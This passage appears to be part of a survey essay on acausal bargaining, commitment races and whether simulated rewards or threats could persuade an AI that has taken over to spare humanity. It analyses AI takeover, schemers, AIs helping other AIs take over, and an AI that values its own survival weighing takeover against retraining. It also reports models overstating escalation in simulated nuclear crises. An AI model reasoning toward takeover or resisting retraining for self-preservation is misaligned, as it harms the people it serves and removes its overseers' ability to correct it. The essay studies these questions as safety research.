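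Agents might also refuse to take part, since a counterpart that expects conflict to do less damage may demand more. They may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements and have to bargain over which to use. A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues sets out conditions under which agents would avoid these problems. One condition is that each agent can verify how the other's commitment would have responded if its own had been different. Simulators who have an AI's program may be able to check this about the AI, but the AI would find it harder to check the simulators.

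The Center notes that a surrogate goal arguably works only if the AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that chooses its demands first, knowing that threats will soon be harmless to it, may choose recklessly, whereas one that adopts the goal first still has something to lose if bargaining fails. AIs therefore still have a reason to act early, but adopting a surrogate goal early also benefits the other side.

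Humans could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting surrogate goals. A developer might sensibly forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, a surviving AI that obeyed this rule could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. It also plans to test whether current models make or recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It has found these models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

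### Would a superintelligence escape the race?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would not need to hurry to commit. An agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment and before its own thinking becomes too complex for the other side to simulate. Until then, it can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment that will probably be compatible with the other's.

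The post also proposes a way to limit the damage from small mistakes. In its example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie before looking at what the other has done. Each then destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus 0.5% of the pie for every 1% its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they waste only 6% of the pie.

More generally, if both demand d% and apply the same rule, each is left with (200 − 3d)%. Demands of 60%, as in the Center's example, would leave each side with 20%, and demands of two-thirds would destroy the whole pie. The rule works well only if the agents guess each other's demands accurately, which the post predicts superintelligences will do.

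Within four days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to anyone who committed to an ultimatum before realising that the exception would exist. The exception seems harmless, since it can't encourage anyone to make an ultimatum. But if agents generally add it, those who commit early and without thinking get their way, and the race may begin again. The author still thinks the rule might stop small disagreements from turning into disasters.

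Yudkowsky, replying to Kokotajlo, argued that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly towards an opponent who seems committed. An agent that yields to unfair demands just rarely enough to make them unprofitable, as Samin recommends, gives nobody a reason to race. Wei Dai was less confident, having worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Dai didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic problem he couldn't resolve, and said he was only describing properties a solution should have.

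Another participant pointed out that, just as Yudkowsky's agent penalises unfair demands, its opponent could penalise anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently intelligent agents not to reward such attempts. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect AIs to converge on decision procedures similar enough for them to coordinate on fair demands.

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that truly rational agents would probably handle commitment races well, but wasn't confident that early AIs would. Their makers might build them to follow standard theories of rational choice, in which an agent responds as well as it can to whatever others do, or the AIs might learn this approach because it works well in simple environments. By the time an AI could change how it reasons, it might already be in a race. In the case of acausal threats, the AI deciding whether to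 spare humans would probably be the one to commit foolishly, if either side did, because it has only just taken over, while its simulators may have had ages to think.

AIs that handled threats only as well as people do might still cope. Kokotajlo noted that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai was less reassured, because people who exploit others today usually have to keep them alive and working, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI aligned with it and let that AI take over. There is also no government to police threats between possible worlds.

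Today's models don't all reason like the agents in Kokotajlo's argument. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 answers out of 100. But with the training described there, Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. Preferring functional decision theory also doesn't determine which of two agents should give way.

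*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analyses more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as readily with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy of themselves. But different model families responded in opposite ways to identical instructions about being rational, which is some evidence that they won't converge.

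Chan (2025) takes acausal interactions between AIs seriously in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*. In a comment on other research, Chan warned that a model that cooperates because it expects others to reason as it does could be exploited by models that reason differently, and cited some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

Models already think about commitment when the stakes seem high. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played simulated nuclear crises against one another. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at middle levels they went further than its signals 70% of the time. Its opponents never adapted, although they could see this pattern in the record of past moves. Newer models may be better at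 predicting each other, but AIs are most likely to make conflicting commitments when they understand the value of commitment and misjudge what their opponents will do.

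## What each incentive costs and how it can backfire

Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise uses up resources when it works, while a threat does so when it fails. People who promise planets to an AI have to hand them over if it spares humans, and people who threaten it have to carry out the punishment if it doesn't. Which incentive takes fewer resources therefore depends on how many AIs comply.

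### Paying for success or for failure

Suppose that humans who kept control of their AI simulate many takeovers, and a share k of the simulated AIs spare the people in their world. Let R be the reward for each AI that complies, and d the price of punishing each AI that doesn't. Rewards then cost kR per simulated AI and penalties cost (1 − k)d, so rewards are cheaper if

k < d / (R + d).

The threshold is 1/11 with the earlier figures of ten planets for the reward and one for the punishment. The table also lists the cost for each real world in which an AI spares humans. This assumes that there is one simulated takeover for every real one and that AIs behave the same way in both.

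| Share of AIs that comply | Rewards, per simulated AI | Penalties, per simulated AI | Rewards, per world spared | Penalties, per world spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No world spared | No world spared |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.99 | 10 | 99 |
| 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 |

If AIs refuse all threats, k is zero, and the simulators use the full resources needed for punishment every time without saving anyone. With a reward, the simulators give up no planets if no AI claims it, but they still have to run the simulations and, under Matolcsi's terms, may provide a server for each AI that fails.

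The resources needed to punish, d, could be far more or far less than one planet. If the simulators only have to shut down a program, d is close to zero and penalties take fewer resources than rewards at almost any k. But d could also be large. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, argues that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out hurts the threatener at least as much as the target, contrary to the common view.

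An AI that refuses threats may still accept offers, so k may differ between the two incentives. Suppose again that the Earth is worth 1,000 planets to the simulators, ignoring the weights of the different worlds. If rewards persuade 90% of AIs, they are worth 0.9 × 990 = 891 planets per AI. Penalties would do better only if they persuaded more than 89.1%. When simulators value the Earth this highly, the share of AIs an incentive persuades matters far more than the number of planets it uses.

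Schelling observes another difference between promises and threats. Someone who promises too much gives up more than necessary, whereas a threat that is too big is usually just superfluous. A person who threatens to set off a grenade when tear gas would have been enough loses nothing by the exaggeration if the other side complies. In the earlier example, where the AI puts a weight of 0.2 on being in a simulation, any reward or penalty above four planets would persuade an AI that responds to both. Each time they work, a reward of ten planets wastes almost six, while a penalty of ten wastes nothing. Simulators who don't know exactly what an AI wants might therefore be tempted to threaten something terrible to make sure the threat is big enough.

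Schelling's reason for restraint is that threats sometimes fail. The threatener may have misjudged the target or failed to communicate the threat, or the target may be unable to comply. Some burglars steal for money and respond to the risk of prison, while others steal for fun and aren't deterred by ordinary threats. An AI with a refusal policy is like a burglar who steals for fun, and a milder penalty would do less damage when the simulators encountered one. The simulators could also threaten a severe penalty but carry it out only some of the time. In the example, a chance of just over 40% of losing ten planets deters a yielding AI as well as a certain loss does, and it cuts the average harm to a refusing AI by more than half.

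A lottery can also reduce the number of planets the simulators give away. If they gave ten planets each to just over 40% of the AIs that spared humans, chosen at random, they would give away an average of just over four planets per compliant AI. This assumes the AI values planets in proportion to their number. An AI that cared mostly about getting its first planet would prefer the smaller, certain reward.

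Simulators can also punish an AI by mistake. Schelling gives the example of a watchdog fierce enough to deter trespassers but which sometimes bites passers-by. Matolcsi's simulators have to judge whether an AI's commitment to humans would last a billion years, and could get this wrong. If they wrongly deny an AI its reward, it loses what it gave up to comply, but if they wrongly punish it, it also suffers the harm it was trying to avoid.

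### Would the simulators keep their word?

Once people have kept control of their AI, neither paying nor punishing makes them any safer. When Matolcsi proposed to commit himself to paying, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised him to promise only that he would think carefully about the scheme once the danger had passed. Wei Dai went further in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, arguing that people today can't bind their future selves even if they want to. If so, an AI can't tell whether the survivors would choose to run the simulations.

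Matolcsi wanted to make the commitment because he expected to change his mind, and he meant his promise as a way to urge his future self to keep it. Today he fears that an AI will kill everyone he loves, and giving up a few planets seems a small sacrifice to prevent that. After a million years of safety, he might decide that he was a total utilitarian after all and that ten planets were too much to give up for one.

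Dai compared this to a child who vows to spend all the money they ever earn on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that the adult would usually keep a solemn childhood promise to spend only one hundred-millionth of their money on action figures. Dai doubted that future people would feel they owed their former selves anything, and also thought the small fraction was misleading. Money matters less to people as they get richer, partly because they run out of good ways to spend it, but future utilitarians could use every extra planet to create more of what they value. A hundred-millionth of their resources would therefore matter more to them than the same fraction of a fortune does to a rich person today.

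Neither side can settle this by argument, since it depends on what people will be like after a change nobody has lived through. Ben Pace, another participant, knew a few adults who had made such commitments to themselves but wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through. Turchin thought the uncertainty wouldn't matter much, because a young AI would put the chance of being rewarded at one half and still accept. If the reward is ten planets, halving the chance of receiving it means that sparing humans is worthwhile for the AI only above a 1/6 chance of being in a simulation, rather than 1/11.

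Matolcsi settled for the conditional promise described earlier, to help pay unless a serious new objection appeared. He invited others to leave similar promises in the comments as a signal to future AIs.

Nelson had tried to solve the same problem in 2007 with a promise whose content nobody would know in advance. In *The Open Promise*, people pledge that after they have safely built a superintelligent AI, they will ask it to find the best promise they could have made beforehand, and then keep that promise. It must satisfy three conditions:

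- Keeping it requires no action before the AI exists.
- It uses no more than about one part in 100,000 of their resources, and nobody has to do anything that they or their society consider blatantly unethical.
- Having made the pledge improves humanity's prospects by at least one part in 100,000, for example by reducing the chance of its destruction from 50% to less than 49.9995%.

If no promise satisfies all three conditions, people owe nothing. The ethical condition protects future people from having to do something terrible, but it also lets an AI identify which threats to discount. In Nelson's example, if a future society forbids inflicting pain on simulated beings, the promise doesn't require anyone to break that rule.

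By 2012, Nelson was less confident that such pledges would matter. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* describes a "credibility gap", in which people no longer want to keep their promise, or use its vagueness to keep it in some trivial and convenient way. The Open Promise seems especially vulnerable to this, since the people who made it would ask their own AI what they owed. Pledges might also be unnecessary. Nelson suggests that a friendly AI could follow a decision theory that leads it to spend some resources on deterrence anyway, even against people's wishes at the time.

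Ordinary promises are easier to believe because somebody can enforce them. A comment on the LessWrong post *Thomas Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* quotes Schelling's remark that a corporation benefits from the right to be sued because this gives it the power to make a promise. Nobody could sue the simulators on behalf of an AI if they broke a promise to it.

In the earlier model, doubt about whether the simulators will follow through weakens both incentives equally. If q is 0.2, c is one planet and the incentive is worth ten, the AI spares humans only if it thinks the simulators are more than 40% likely to follow through, whether they have promised planets or threatened to take something away. But there are several reasons to expect people to keep promises more reliably than they carry out threats.

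An AI that has spared people has done its part, so withholding the reward would cheat it, whereas dropping a threat cheats nobody. In another passage quoted in the same discussion, Schelling says that if the threatener hasn't defined exactly which behaviour will bring punishment, both sides will want an excuse to avoid it when the time comes to decide. An AI that killed a few thousand people while taking over, then protected everyone else, would easily give the simulators such an excuse.

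Simulators can also make up for doubts about a promise by offering more. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that they will keep the promise, offering 20 planets is as good as offering 10 with certainty. Making a threat harsher is less reliable, because people who hesitate to carry out a mild punishment would presumably hesitate more over a severe one. And if the AI expects them to give up on punishing an AI that never yields, it has a reason never to yield.

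However, ten planets are harder to give up than one, and total utilitarians would be tempted to break the promise. Some people want revenge even when it achieves nothing, and they would be tempted to carry out the threat. Still, keeping the promise takes only a minority willing to give planets from their own share, whereas carrying out the threat might need the whole society's permission if it has laws about how its members may treat simulated minds.

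### How penalties backfire

By the calculation above, the resources used for punishment hardly matter to people who value the Earth at 1,000 planets. But others may respond to the punishment, and their response could do much more harm.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, gave the earlier warning that mature superintelligences might retaliate against anyone who fools young ones. Matolcsi could reply that his deals were good for the AIs, but someone who made threats couldn't say the same. A rogue AI that has won in another world has a universe of resources, and may be able to predict which human civilisations punish copies of AIs like it. It could refuse to trade with those civilisations, or harm something in its own world that they care about. People elsewhere lose little by provoking an AI that would have killed its humans anyway, but they make matters worse if it would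 have kept them alive.

Humans may want to trade with these same AIs later. In a comment on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, Matolcsi suggested that the first acausal deals should be among the winners of the AI race, both human groups and rogue AIs, in branches of history that split after the release of ChatGPT. Once they had learned to live together, they could bargain as a coalition with more distant worlds. Humans who had already punished some of its members would start from a bad position.

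Humans might also be under observation. The post proposes simulations in which a powerful agent believes that it rules its universe unchallenged. The simulators give it more resources if it treats weaker beings kindly and slightly fewer if it doesn't. They avoid harsh punishment because they may be in such a test too. Suppose people own a billion planets and think there is a one in 100 million chance that someone will take everything from them for being cruel to an AI. If each decision to punish is a separate test, each one carries an expected loss of ten planets. The probability is invented, and Matolcsi doubted that anyone could work out what such remote simulators wanted, since they might care about rocks or octopuses. But even a small chance is enough to discourage punishment when people have so much to lose.

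Threats could do the most damage by becoming normal, because humans are easier to threaten than many AIs. An AI that wants to extort something from people can create other people on its own computers and threaten to torture them. It needs nothing from outside its own territory. A paperclip maximiser is harder to threaten in this way. If humans make a paperclip and then melt it, the number of paperclips is the same as before. To reduce the number, they would have to destroy paperclips that the AI already has, or withhold some that they would otherwise have made. (If the AI values each paperclip for as long as it exists, it would even gain from one that humans made in order to melt it later.)

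Humans would have far less leverage than an AI in an exchange of threats. This wouldn't matter if everyone ignored threats. But if threats work, humans might save the Earth with one, while an AI might extract far more from humans by threatening simulated people. Threatening an AI needn't cause other agents to threaten humans, because agents in different worlds don't see and copy one another's behaviour. But if humans conclude that threats are worth making, they should expect others to reason similarly, including AIs that know what people find unbearable.

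Penalties may harm beings that matter morally, which is Matolcsi's main objection to them. Simulators can't avoid this problem by punishing only AIs that feel nothing, because a rogue AI that could feel would then know it wasn't in a simulation, and the penalty would no longer deter it.

The harm also grows with the number of simulations. If simulators run a million of them, they have to punish 100,000 AIs if 90% comply, and all million if none do. With rewards, simulators can run more simulations without using more planets by giving each AI less. They can't divide a punishment this way without weakening it, because each AI has to fear a penalty that outweighs what it would gain by killing people.

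### How rewards backfire

An AI can earn a reward for sparing humans only by first gaining the power to kill them. In the earlier example, the offer of ten planets makes a successful takeover worth 1.2 planets more to an AI that spares people, while the threat of a ten-planet penalty makes it worth 0.8 less. This difference is trivial to an AI that wants as many planets as possible and hopes to win the universe. It could matter more to an AI with modest goals, such as its own survival.

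To correct this, Matolcsi proposes that simulators save a copy of any AI that could have schemed but instead let people retrain it, then revive and reward that copy. The simulators would have to distinguish an AI that chose not to scheme from one that never had the chance, but they might be able to do this by inspecting its simulated mind.

The rule may not be enough by itself, because it rewards only simulated AIs. Consider an AI that cares only about surviving with its present values. It puts a 20% chance on being in a simulation, and thinks that an attempted takeover would succeed 70% of the time and otherwise get it shut down. Under Matolcsi's terms for such AIs, taking over and then handing over power gives it a 70% chance of survival. Letting people retrain it gives it only a 20% chance, since nobody has promised to revive it if it is in the real world. Let v be the chance that people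 in the real world would also save and revive a copy. The AI does better by accepting the training if

0.2 + 0.8v > 0.7,

which means that v must be above 62.5%. The people who build an AI may therefore have to make it an offer of their own. Matolcsi favours this too, and thinks that if humanity succeeds, it should pay the AIs that worked for it in planets or even percentages of the universe.

*AI welfare as a demotivator for takeover*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, argues for making the alternative to takeover more attractive. In its account, an AI's decision to attempt takeover depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to get caught, how bad its situation would be if it didn't try, and how willing it is to take risks. Safety researchers already do a lot of work on catching AIs, so the post concentrates on improving the AIs' situation. Good treatment now has an advantage over distant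 rewards, because an AI can see how people treat it instead of guessing what they would do in another world.

Distant rewards could also lead an AI to help another AI take over. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes AIs that want influence through deployment, or something closely tied to gaining it, from schemers, which want what that influence would bring about. An AI of either kind might help with a takeover if it expected the winner to reward its helpers afterwards. If humans taught AIs to take promises from the future seriously, they could not ensure that the AIs listened only to promises from humans.

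People might also become complacent if they thought an AI would spare them, which Matolcsi warns against. Even if the scheme works, humanity would lose everything beyond the Earth, a huge tragedy to anyone who hopes it will fill the universe with good things. The scheme also doesn't protect people well during the takeover itself. Matolcsi agrees with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people and would probably be a mistake even if it didn't.

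Complacency would also make the rewards harder to provide, since fewer successful worlds would have to provide them for more failed ones. Habryka similarly argues in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that trade with other worlds can multiply the benefit of solving the AI control problem but can't replace solving it, because the rewards come from the humans who succeed. Habryka therefore thinks such trade gives people little reason to act differently today.

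### The people inside the simulations

Both incentives may require simulating people as well as AIs. In an earlier example, humans kept control in one world out of a thousand and ran a million simulations there. If each simulation contained eight billion conscious people, eight quadrillion people would live through a simulated takeover to save about eight trillion in the other 999 worlds, or roughly a thousand simulated people for each person saved. Some of the simulated people would die before the simulators stopped the AI, and many would already have lived through wars and diseases.

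Matolcsi therefore holds that simulated people, like simulated AIs, should eventually be glad to exist. Ideally, the simulated humans and animals would have no experiences, or consenting actors from outside the simulation would play them. If the AI would notice the difference, the simulators should give the people an afterlife good enough to make up for what they suffered. Matolcsi admits that some people doubt that every harm can be made up for, and that it may be hard to guarantee people's gratitude while leaving them free to decide. If the simulators had to use real planets surrounded by fake stars, actors might be the only way to avoid creating real victims.

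*Karma Tests* suggests that the simulators skip any computation that involves suffering, use actors to estimate what would have happened, and edit the AI's beliefs so it doesn't notice the gaps. If the AI chose to torture someone, an actor would take the victim's place and the victim would leave the simulation. This protects the victims by interfering with the AI's mind. Matolcsi considered something similar, tampering with an AI's estimate of humanity's chances, and wasn't sure it was ethically permissible.

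Habryka questioned whether such rewards are worthwhile, since people who kept control could recreate the lost Earth in their own universe, as a simulation or a physical reserve. That seems a lot easier than rewarding an AI in another world for leaving the original alone. Whether a recreation is a good substitute depends on what people want to save. Someone who wants more worlds like Earth might as well build one, but copies elsewhere would probably not satisfy someone who doesn't want their friends to die.

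Greenblatt suggested that people might avoid the ethical problems by predicting what an AI would do without simulating it. Prediction would be enough to trade with an AI that reasons updatelessly, but a causal reasoner responds only if it might be in a simulation. Matolcsi also wasn't sure that anyone could predict such a complex agent accurately without creating a mind that has experiences. If no one can, even a purely acausal trade could involve creating an AI, and perhaps the people it threatens, to find out what it would do.
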